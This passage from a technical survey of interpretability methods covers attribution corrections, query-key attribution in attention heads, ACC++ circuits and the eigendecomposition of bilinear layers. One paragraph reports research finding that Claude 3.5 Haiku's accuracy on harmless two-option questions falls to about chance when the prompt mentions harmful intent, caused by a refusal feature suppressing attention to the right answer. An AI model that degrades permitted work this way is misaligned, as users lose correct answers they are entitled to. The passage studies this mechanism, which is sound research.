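Halving mattered much more than the softmax change. Edin and colleagues removed each modification in turn on five models with gated feed-forward layers and six text datasets, and measured how much deleting the highest-scoring tokens hurt the prediction. Without halving, the scores were worse in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, often by half or more. Without the softmax change, they were worse in 17, usually only slightly. This is better evidence for the half rule than the relevance-patching results, where all the rules changed at once. But GIM halves gradients in attention as well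 as in feed-forward layers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of halving at the SwiGLU gates. Edin and colleagues call the rule an oversimplification because a component may contribute more to one factor than to the other.

The difference in targets shows up when each method is evaluated on the other's test. Zhang and Wang found that GIM's attributions for single heads were less accurate than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark instead keeps the highest-scoring connections between components, patches all the others, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit may omit connections that favour the wrong answer. The first two columns below come from Zhang and Wang and the third from Edin and colleagues.

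| Model and task | Attribution patching | Five-step Hessian correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.19 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.43 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

GIM ties for first on GPT-2 and ranks first everywhere else. This makes sense because the benchmark patches many connections at once and GIM estimates joint effects. On the benchmark's other measure, which rewards circuits for behaving like the full model rather than outperforming it, GIM does only about as well as integrated gradients.

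### Pairs of components

Even a perfect correction for each component would miss some redundancy between components. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort lists of numbers, each with four layers and four heads per layer. In each network, Ye selected components that had large weight gradients but little effect on their own. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

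Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares the joint loss with the average single loss, not with the sum of the single losses. For two components the sum would be 6.2 points and the ratio about 7, and the ratio would be lower for more components. The networks also varied widely. In one, the single losses averaged 9 points and the joint loss was 14, which does not suggest redundancy. In another, removing a single component slightly improved accuracy on average, while removing all of them cut it by 73 points. An exact correction would give each component its true individual effect, about 3 points on average, but would not account for the other 40 points of the joint loss.

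Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive the missing term for two connections that enter the same component. If patching them changes the component's input by Δm₁ and Δm₂, their interaction is approximately

Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂

where Q is the Hessian of the output with respect to that input. If the component multiplies a gate by a signal, and one connection raises the gate by 0.5 while the other lowers the signal by 2, the interaction is −1, the same cross term as before. If both connections affect only the signal, it is zero.

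It's unclear how much this term matters for finding circuits. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict which connections belong to a circuit, using small transformers whose circuits were known. On 16 new cases, its median area under the ROC curve was 0.946. A version that could not pass information between connections scored 0.926, so information about single connections was nearly enough to match the full network.

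The number of pairs is a problem in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 523,776 pairs of heads. Zhang and Wang, whose method corrects each component separately, estimate that measuring the interactions among n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. This estimate seems too high, because the product for a change in one head contains that head's cross terms with all the others. About n products should be enough, followed by n² dot products, each of which takes much less computation.

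More seriously, these cross terms can vanish where redundancy is strongest. In the head with scores of 5, 5 and 0, the mixed derivative for the first two scores is only about −0.002, although suppressing both removes the whole output. Tan and colleagues also give an exact version of their formula, but it equals the four-term interaction, which takes only four runs of the model and no derivatives. Testing every pair in a shortlist of 20 heads takes 190 joint patches on top of the 20 single ones, which is practical even for a large model. Choosing the shortlist is harder, because redundant heads have little effect alone and may be left off it.

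## Why does an attention head attend where it does?

An attention weight is a gate on the value vector. The score that softmax turns into this weight is itself a product, this time of two tokens' vectors. Let x be the vector of the attending token (the query side) and y the vector of a token it could attend to (the key side). Then

score = (W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀMy, with M = W_Qᵀ W_K

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed. To explain the gate, we first have to find out which parts of x and y produced the score.

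### What frozen attention leaves out

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) left attention scores unexplained to make the rest of the model easier to trace. Its attribution graphs show how a model arrived at a particular output. Most nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that are active on few inputs. For example, one feature might be active only on the names of aunts and uncles. A separately trained network finds the features and replaces the feed-forward layers. Each edge measures how much one feature adds to another's input.

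Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and the normalisation layers' scale factors constant at their values on the prompt. This makes every edge linear, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. As with the signal-take-all rule, the graph does not trace back to whatever set the gate.

On many prompts, the interesting part is how the model chooses where to attend, and Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases. In one prompt, the narrator recalls visiting Aunt Sally, and the next sentence breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it chose that token. For a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer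 B to the letter B in the prompt, but it doesn't show how the model chose 1945 over the other two years.

Words that affect the output only by changing attention weights are also missing from the graph. When a model completed an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph showed almost no influence from the word "National" on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected the attention weights.

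### Multiplying out the score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with a method called QK attribution. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each token's vector as a sum of a few active features plus a remainder:

x = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ + remainder, y = Σⱼ cⱼvⱼ + remainder

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of the features, and aᵢ and cⱼ are their activations. The remainder consists of a constant bias and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Because the score is bilinear, it multiplies out into one term for every pair:

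score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢcⱼ(uᵢᵀMvⱼ) + terms with a remainder

The researcher then lists the terms by size. For example, suppose a text mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later ends with "Aunt Mary". Haiku continues with "Sue", so some head must attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue". The table uses features that Kamath and colleagues found on this prompt, but the numbers are invented. Activations are in brackets, and the last factor in each product is the weight uᵢᵀMvⱼ.

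| Query side | Key side: "token after 'Mary'" (3) | Key side: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |

Most of the score of 3.7 comes from two separate matches between query and key features. Kamath and colleagues also found strong contributions from these two matches in the real model, but not from the other two combinations. Scoring each feature individually, as gradient × input does, doesn't show which query feature matched which key feature. It gives the query features 3.2 and 0.5 and the key features 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to twice the score.

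The choice of interaction index makes no difference to the result here, though it matters a lot elsewhere. A query feature and a key feature have the same joint effect on the score whatever other features are present. With a zero baseline, the Shapley interaction index, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap therefore all assign 3 to the first pair, as does the mixed second derivative multiplied by the two activations. These measures no longer agree after the softmax, which makes each weight depend on every token's score.

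### Finding the heads that matter

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of tokens, so we also need to know which heads to examine. In the original attribution graphs, an edge can span many layers and pass through a chain of heads. If an edge spans ten layers of 16 heads each, and a path can use one head or skip the layer each time, there are 17¹⁰, or about two trillion, paths.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder at every layer and drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers. No path can then contain more than one head. For a source feature with activation a and direction v, and a target feature with activation a′ and direction v′, head h contributes

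a · a′ · (v′ᵀO_hV_hv) · A_h

to the edge. V_h and O_h are the matrices that the head uses to read the value and write its output, and A_h is its attention weight from the target token to the source token. This contribution is called the head loading. The researcher picks an important edge, uses the head loadings to find the heads behind it, and then lists the feature pairs that produced those heads' scores.

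They also tried placing the features on the outputs of the attention layers and replacing each attention layer with a trained substitute. In both approaches, errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graph.

### Names and opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Aunt Sally prompt is a case of induction, in which a model repeats whatever followed the current word earlier in the text. First, some heads attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it and record on "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from a "first name" feature on the query side and a "title preceding a name" feature on the key side. Later heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

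To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues selected the 3% to 10% of heads with the highest loadings and, in those heads, removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features of "Sally" from the key side only. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The edit didn't change the value vectors, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. This is good evidence that these features affect the output through the attention weights.

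In another prompt, Haiku completes the French for "the opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but didn't explain the reversal. The head loadings traced these edges to a small group of heads. Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side of these heads made "grand" much less likely, and Haiku began to predict synonyms of "small" such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening the adjective features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

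### Choosing an answer, and avoiding it

On the question about the war, a "correct answer" feature is active on the tokens of option B. It raises the scores of certain heads by interacting with query features that represent having to answer a multiple-choice question. It also interacts with the constant bias on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even in other contexts. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to option A or C. They could not work out how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors obscured the earlier steps.

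Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a follow-up on 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When the prompt also contained a statement of harmful intent, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, although the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. A query feature associated with refusing and redirecting interacted with key features for harmful content and lowered the attention scores. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

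Weakening the refusal feature on the query side of some middle-layer heads restored accuracy to 93%. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore accuracy, but strengthening it on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that several harm-related features may share the role, and found that the unexplained remainder also interacts with the refusal feature. The list of pairs therefore included a real cause but not all of the key-side causes.

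### Is a banana yellow?

The most informative case for gating is a yes-or-no question. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive strong inputs from fairly generic features on the word "banana". These inputs differ slightly between the two prompts, but the differences don't explain why the answers change.

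The difference is in which heads carry the information. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance heads", which do so when it doesn't. Yellow with banana raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, and red with banana does the reverse. Each group writes a different result, which later becomes "Yes" or "No". Here the gates carry the information that decides the answer, so a method that credits only the signal would attribute both answers to "banana".

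They tested this on the yellow prompt by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change than the reverse, perhaps because several concordance heads each check a different property.

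The same heads also respond to arithmetic. Given "18+5=23", Haiku answers "Yes", and with 6 in place of 5 it answers "No". A query feature for numbers that are 5 apart interacts with the key feature for 5 or 6. The pair that includes 5 raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while the pair that includes 6 does the opposite. Kamath and colleagues did not find clear evidence, in either the banana case or the arithmetic one, that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the prompt.

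### The same heads on ordinary text

A head's role on one prompt can be a small part of what it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for browsing a head's attention across a large body of text and computing QK attributions for any pair of tokens. Luger and colleagues used it to re-examine the head that selects multiple-choice answers in Haiku. None of the head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The head also selected sentiment labels and material from dialogues. Each time, it matched a key feature that marks content as relevant with a query feature for being about to use such content. These "relevant" features point in nearly unrelated directions in the token's vector, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think this is a single general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced.

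Another head, known for helping Haiku track line width, has at least two unrelated functions. It attends between the pieces of long words and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". QK attributions for individual years suggest a rule that covers 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. So a list of feature pairs can suggest the wrong rule even when it is correct for every example examined.

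A third head attends to things that don't belong. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, one of them wrongly, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. The head's query and key matrices cause this by reversing the similarity between a country and its own cities. The average cosine similarity between their token vectors is +0.17, but after the matrices are applied it is −0.47, compared with close to zero for cities elsewhere.

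This head also shows why looking at tokens can mislead. In one text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution found a Zambian feature on the "a", which an earlier head had copied from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08, as expected. But replacing it with the 51 other African countries gave a median weight of only 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains just part of the original 0.87.

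### Tracing without a feature dictionary

QK attribution needs a trained set of features. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take their directions from the head's own matrix instead. A singular value decomposition splits M into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side, such that each query direction interacts only with its partner. Their method, ACC++, works as follows:

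1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with a high attention weight.
2. Split each token's vector into the outputs of all earlier heads and feed-forward layers, and split each output along the singular directions.
3. Use integrated gradients to score how much each piece contributes to the attention weight.
4. Remove the highest-scoring pieces one by one until the weight falls below a threshold.

The pieces removed are the causes of the attention, and repeating the procedure on the heads that wrote them builds a circuit for that prompt. The important difference from QK attribution is that steps 3 and 4 use the weight after softmax. A piece that raises the scores of all tokens equally gets no credit. An earlier version, ACC, used a linear substitute for the weight and produced much larger circuits on the name task:

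| Model | Nodes: ACC | Nodes: ACC++ | Edges: ACC | Edges: ACC++ | Edges with an interpretable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

For the last column, a language model described each edge from examples, and a judge model used the description to try to tell strong examples from random text. An edge counted if the judge did significantly better than chance, which is a lenient test. The share of edges that passed was smallest in the largest model.

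The circuits show that one head can attend to the right name for different reasons. In GPT-2 small, a name-copying head in layer 9 receives quite different inputs depending on the order of the names. If the name to be copied comes second in the opening pair, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair. If it comes first, the inputs are more general cues about repeated structure. Pythia's circuits vary more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names. Averaging over prompts would blur these differences. But ACC++ does not trace computation inside feed-forward layers, so some of its explanations stop early.

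Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, tested a third approach on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They average the products of query and key entries over cases where a chosen property matches between query and key, then subtract the average over cases where it doesn't. The difference isolates the directions through which that property affects the attention score.

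In prompts such as "the jam is in box Z", some heads find the right box using both the order of the object-box pairs and the identity of the object. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping both components between two boxes moved most of the attention from one to the other, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. For heads that pick out items of a named category, swapping five dimensions moved much of the attention, but not all. The method can also show how much of each attention score the chosen properties leave unexplained. Its main limitation is that someone has to propose the properties first.

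### Competition and position

The terms in a QK attribution add up to a score, but the gate is the weight after softmax. If "Sue" scores 3.7 and the only other token with non-negligible weight also scores 3.7, each gets a weight of 0.5. If the other token scores 0.7, "Sue" gets 0.95, and if it scores 6.7, "Sue" gets 0.05. The list of pairs for "Sue" is the same in all three cases. A term that adds 10 to every token's score would top the list without affecting any weight.

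The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights, so subtracting one token's list from the other's explains exactly why the head preferred one of them. A long prompt has too many competing tokens to compare by hand, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important ones. Luger and colleagues add that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score, and that examining one pair of tokens at a time would never reveal this rule. To address this, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes scores between features directly from the model's weights and applies softmax across all possible key features. But a real prompt contains only some of those features, so the one that receives the most attention can differ from the one this calculation predicts.

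Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the weight of a feature pair varies with the distance between the tokens. If two matching directions have a weight of 0.5 at distance zero and turn by 0.1 radians per token, the weight is 0.27 at ten tokens and −0.21 at twenty. Franco and colleagues handle this by rotating the token vectors before the analysis, which gives the correct score with a single matrix per head. The Haiku study leaves the effect of position for later work, including how a head picks the most recent of several names with titles.

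### Missing features and shared work

Errors in the feature dictionary matter more for a product than for a sum. If the features account for 80% of what a head reads on each side, feature pairs explain only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score, and the other 36% involves the unexplained part of at least one side. The graphs also have a weakness between attention layers. Kamath and colleagues placed their features on the token's vector at each layer, so the edges through feed-forward layers are gradients, which may hold only for the prompt being studied. The transcoder graphs of Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem because their features replace the feed-forward layers.

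The number of feature pairs is another obstacle. With 100 active features on each side, a single attention score has 10,000 terms. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to train features that each interact with only one partner, which would leave 100 terms. They couldn't reproduce real attention patterns well with a reasonable number of such features, and nearly all of the match they did get came from about a thousand induction features. Another option is to change the model by training it to have sparse attention, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes. Explaining 90% of the attribution in that model took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary GPT-2.

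It's also unclear whether a head is the right unit to explain. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each attention feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, which suggests that heads jointly carry out some computations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces and found that the pieces in attention layers typically span several heads. One query piece and one key piece together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". However, Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed case in a real large language model of a behaviour that can be understood only by looking at several heads together.

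*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of simpler heads, few of which are active at once. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs built from such heads for Qwen3-1.7B. Each head writes in a single direction, which makes its output easier to label. But Luger and colleagues point out that the head's attention scores still depend on many dimensions of the query and key, so labeling its output does not explain why it attends where it does.

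Heads can also compensate for one another. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to edit many heads at once, probably because later heads began to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped. When they froze the attention of all the heads they weren't editing, they needed fewer than half as many edits for the same effect. An exact explanation of one head's score can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when that head changes.

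## How are interactions read off the weights of a bilinear layer?

An attention score expands exactly into a sum over pairs of features because the head applies no nonlinear function to the query or the key before multiplying them. A SwiGLU layer also multiplies two projections of a vector, but it first applies the Swish function to one of them, and the result no longer splits into a sum over features. Without the Swish, the layer is bilinear and can be expanded in the same way.

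Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed building language models from bilinear layers to make them easier to analyse. The argument starts with ReLU, which we can think of as a gate that is 1 for units with a positive projection and 0 for the rest. The gate depends on the sign of the sum of all the features' projections, so each feature's effect on it depends on the rest of the input. In a bilinear layer the gate is a linear projection, so each feature adds its own amount to it regardless of the others.

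More broadly, Sharkey hoped to avoid listing features. A network may represent far more features than it has units, perhaps too many to examine one by one. But if a layer builds new features only from pairs of old ones, we might understand how it builds them, much as we can understand a program from its code without listing every possible output. The note is theoretical and contains no experiments.

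### The interaction matrix

A bilinear layer computes

output = P(Wx ⊗ Vx)

where Wx contains the gates, Vx contains the signals, and P mixes their products. If w and v are the rows of W and V for one hidden unit, that unit computes

(w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢvⱼ · xᵢxⱼ

so the weight of each pair of inputs is wᵢvⱼ. Now choose an output direction u, such as the one that raises the logit of a particular word. Each hidden unit contributes to u with some fixed weight c, which depends on u and P. Adding up the units gives

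output along u = xᵀQx, with Qᵢⱼ = Σ c·wᵢvⱼ, summed over all hidden units

Q is the interaction matrix for u. Stacking the interaction matrices of all the output dimensions gives a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three indices, one for the output and two for the inputs. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the tensor has 134 million entries, although the layer's three weight matrices have only 3.1 million. In practice nobody needs to store the tensor, because the matrix for a single output direction has 262,144 entries and is easy to compute from the weights.

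About half of these entries are redundant. Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ both multiply xᵢxⱼ, so only their sum affects the output, and we can replace each with their average. This makes Q symmetric and discards the antisymmetric part, in which the two entries are equal and opposite, so their contributions always cancel. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that if two bilinear layers compute the same function, their symmetric tensors are identical, however different their weights look.

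Symmetrizing the matrix discards, among other things, the difference between gate and signal. Suppose the input is (g, s), and a hidden unit reads g with W and s with V. Its matrix has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. If the unit reads s with W and g with V, the 1 is in the bottom left corner. Both matrices have the same symmetric version, with zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. A bilinear layer has no Swish on one side to make it the gate, so swapping W and V doesn't change the output. In attention the two sides can't be swapped, because the query and the key come from different tokens.

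The Hessian of xᵀQx is 2Q at every input, so it can't vanish through saturation and doesn't need to be averaged along a path. As with attention scores, the choice of Shapley interaction index makes no difference. With a zero baseline, the pair i and j gets a score of 2Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ. For a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 4, with Qᵢⱼ = ½, that is 2 × ½ × 0.5 × 4 = 2. Unlike Q, these scores depend on the input and the baseline.

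Biases fit the same scheme if we add an extra input that always equals 1. A bias is then the weight on that input, and the entry for xᵢ and the constant is the effect that xᵢ has alone. Sharkey suggests setting the gate-side bias to 1 and keeping the rest of the gate, g, small. The product is then (1 + g)·s = s + g·s, so the gate is open by default and g is a correction to it.

No fixed tensor of this kind reproduces a layer with a nonlinear gate. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes TensorLens, which represents a whole transformer as one fourth-order tensor, but that tensor depends on the input. When the projection z is close to zero, Swish(z) is close to z/2, so a SwiGLU unit behaves like a bilinear unit with half the weight. The approximation is poor by z = 3, where the gate is 2.86 instead of 1.5, and by z = −3, where it is −0.14 instead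 of −1.5.

### Three ways to analyse the tensor

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) turned the proposal into three analyses. Which one applies depends on what the researcher already knows about the layer.

If sparse autoencoders have found features on both sides of the layer, researchers can rewrite the tensor in terms of those features. Let f and f′ be the directions of two input features, and let Q be the interaction matrix for an output feature's encoder direction. Then fᵀQf′ is the weight with which the two input features jointly activate the output feature. The output feature's activation is the sum, over all pairs of input features, of this weight times the two input activations, with a negative total set to zero. As with attention scores, the input autoencoder's reconstruction error affects both factors of the product.

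If only the output direction is known, the researcher can decompose Q into eigenvectors. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … and real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … such that

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

There are no cross terms, so each eigenvector contributes separately to the output. The contribution has the sign of the eigenvalue and grows with the square of the input's dot product with the eigenvector. Keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q of that rank. The output direction can also be a difference, such as one answer's logit minus another's.

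If no features are known, a singular value decomposition of the whole tensor finds the output directions with the strongest interactions. The researcher flattens the two input indices into one, which turns the tensor into a matrix, and decomposes that matrix into pairs, each with an output direction and an interaction matrix. They can then decompose each interaction matrix into eigenvectors, as before.

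### A single gate has two eigenvalues

The symmetric matrix of g·s, with ½ off the diagonal, has eigenvalues of +½ and −½. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so the decomposition is

g·s = ½·((g + s)/√2)² − ½·((g − s)/√2)² = [(g + s)² − (g − s)²]/4

The product of a gate g and a signal s is a difference of two squares, gs = ¼(g + s)² − ¼(g − s)². A ReLU network can approximate a product using this identity, but in a bilinear layer it holds exactly. A single gate therefore appears as two eigenvalues of opposite sign, with eigenvectors that each mix the gate and the signal.

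| Gate, signal | Positive eigenvector | Negative eigenvector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 4 | 5.06 | −3.06 | 2 |
| 1, 4 | 6.25 | −2.25 | 4 |
| 0, 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.5, −4 | 3.06 | −5.06 | −2 |

When the gate is shut, two large contributions cancel, whereas most first-order scores are zero. Neither contribution means much alone. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would wrongly conclude that a signal of 4 activates the output even with the gate shut.

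The two factors can be recovered from the two eigenvectors because a difference of squares factors as p² − q² = (p + q)(p − q). If the eigenvalues are λ and −μ, the factors project the input onto two directions whose cosine similarity is (λ − μ)/(λ + μ). Equal and opposite eigenvalues therefore mean that the gate and the signal use perpendicular directions. If the directions are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and −0.25. If the unit vectors are the same, the product is a square and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.

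However, the same identity means that we can't safely infer a gate from its pair of eigenvalues. A layer that compares two detectors, by squaring one and subtracting the square of the other, has the same pair. In Pearce and colleagues' singular value decomposition of a digit classifier, the most important output direction separates digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from digits with a strong horizontal one (mainly 5), and its largest eigenvalues are 0.34 and −0.35. This could be described as a product of two readings or, more naturally, as "vertical minus horizontal". The weights are consistent with both descriptions, so the choice depends on which directions are meaningful to us.

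The eigendecomposition can also fail to separate several gates in one output. If g₁ and g₂ both scale a signal s, the output g₁s + g₂s has two nonzero eigenvalues, about +0.71 and −0.71, because the layer in effect has one gate, g₁ + g₂. If the two gates scale different signals with equal strength, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, −½ and −½. Repeated eigenvalues don't have unique eigenvectors, so the decomposition doesn't determine which gate scales which signal.

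### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues began by training small image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Each classifier had an embedding, one bilinear layer and an output for each of ten classes. For each class, they computed the interaction matrix and displayed its main eigenvectors as images.

Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. For the digit 5, the largest were 0.14 and −0.18. Its first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the lower part of the digit. The negative ones mostly detect signs of other digits, such as an upward curve in the top right where a 5 would have its horizontal stroke. In the clothing classifier, the eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Squaring is well suited to detecting edges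 because the square of the difference between two neighbouring pixels is large when one is bright and the other dark, whichever is which, and small when they match.

The negative eigenvectors can determine which digit the model predicts. In one case, a badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The model still classified it correctly, because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8.

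Cancellation between eigenvectors also occurs in practice. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of this work, found that the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector detects a horizontal line in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 doesn't, so it probably cancels the positive eigenvector's response to 4s. Interpreting the positive eigenvector by the inputs that activate it most, as is usually done with features, would therefore be misleading.

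The main eigenvectors are fairly stable across models of the same size. Pearce and colleagues trained five models at each of several sizes, from 30 to 1,000 dimensions. Between models of the same size, the top eigenvectors for a digit had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, usually higher in the larger models. Similarity was lower between models of different sizes. In the 2024 paper, the best matches between a 30-dimensional and a 300-dimensional model had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6, though the matched eigenvectors often looked alike. Ten eigenvectors per digit were enough to keep accuracy within one percentage point of the full model's.

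How clear the eigenvectors were depended on how the researchers trained the model. Without regularisation, the eigenvectors had large values at a few pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach, which suggests overfitting to unusual examples. Adding random noise to the training images removed these values and, in moderate amounts, raised accuracy from 97.6% to 98.1%. The 2025 paper states in one place that noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but in its measurements noise increased the number, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced it.

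The decomposition also works for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) uses it to split the layers of game-playing agents into "eigenfilters".

### A hidden rule and adversarial masks

Pearce and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using a task from a public interpretability challenge. In the task, a classifier labels a digit image "true" if it closely resembles either one particular picture of a 1 or the same picture with light and dark reversed. Contestants had worked out the original network's rule by combining several methods, and they needed the training images and a hint.

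Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue was large, at 0.19, and the next were 0.02, −0.04 and −0.02. Its eigenvector was a recognisable picture of the target and was enough to do the task. The smaller components seemed to reflect overfitting and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

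This method succeeded in reading a rule from weights alone, but the task suits it unusually well. An image's overlap with the target is strongly positive for the target itself and strongly negative for its negative, so the square of the overlap is large for both. One eigenvector of a bilinear layer therefore captures the rule almost exactly. The exception is the threshold between "true" and "false", which the model needed biases to learn well. The researchers also trained their own network instead of decomposing the one in the challenge, which wasn't bilinear.

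The adversarial masks are better evidence that the eigenvectors affect the model's answers. A mask is a fixed pattern that, when added to any image, should make the model classify it as a chosen digit. Adding an eigenvector directly would not work well, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap and the pattern would raise the scores of several digits at once. Pearce and colleagues instead solved for a pattern whose overlap is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other main ones. This required no training and no runs of the model.

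The masks for the digit 3 don't look like a 3. They still lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with shuffled pixels, and they raised the share of images that the model classified as a 3. For the model without regularisation, the researchers made a mask by hand using only edge pixels, which are active in fewer than 1% of the images, and it also worked. The eigenvectors therefore revealed a weakness that ordinary test images would rarely trigger.

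### Pairs of words

In a language model, the input to a feed-forward layer is the sum of the current token's vector and what attention heads have copied from earlier tokens. Sharkey multiplied this sum out for a model with one attention layer and one bilinear layer. The result contains products of the current token with itself, of the current token with a copied token, and of two copied tokens. Each copied token is multiplied by its attention weight, so a product of two copied tokens also contains a product of two attention weights.

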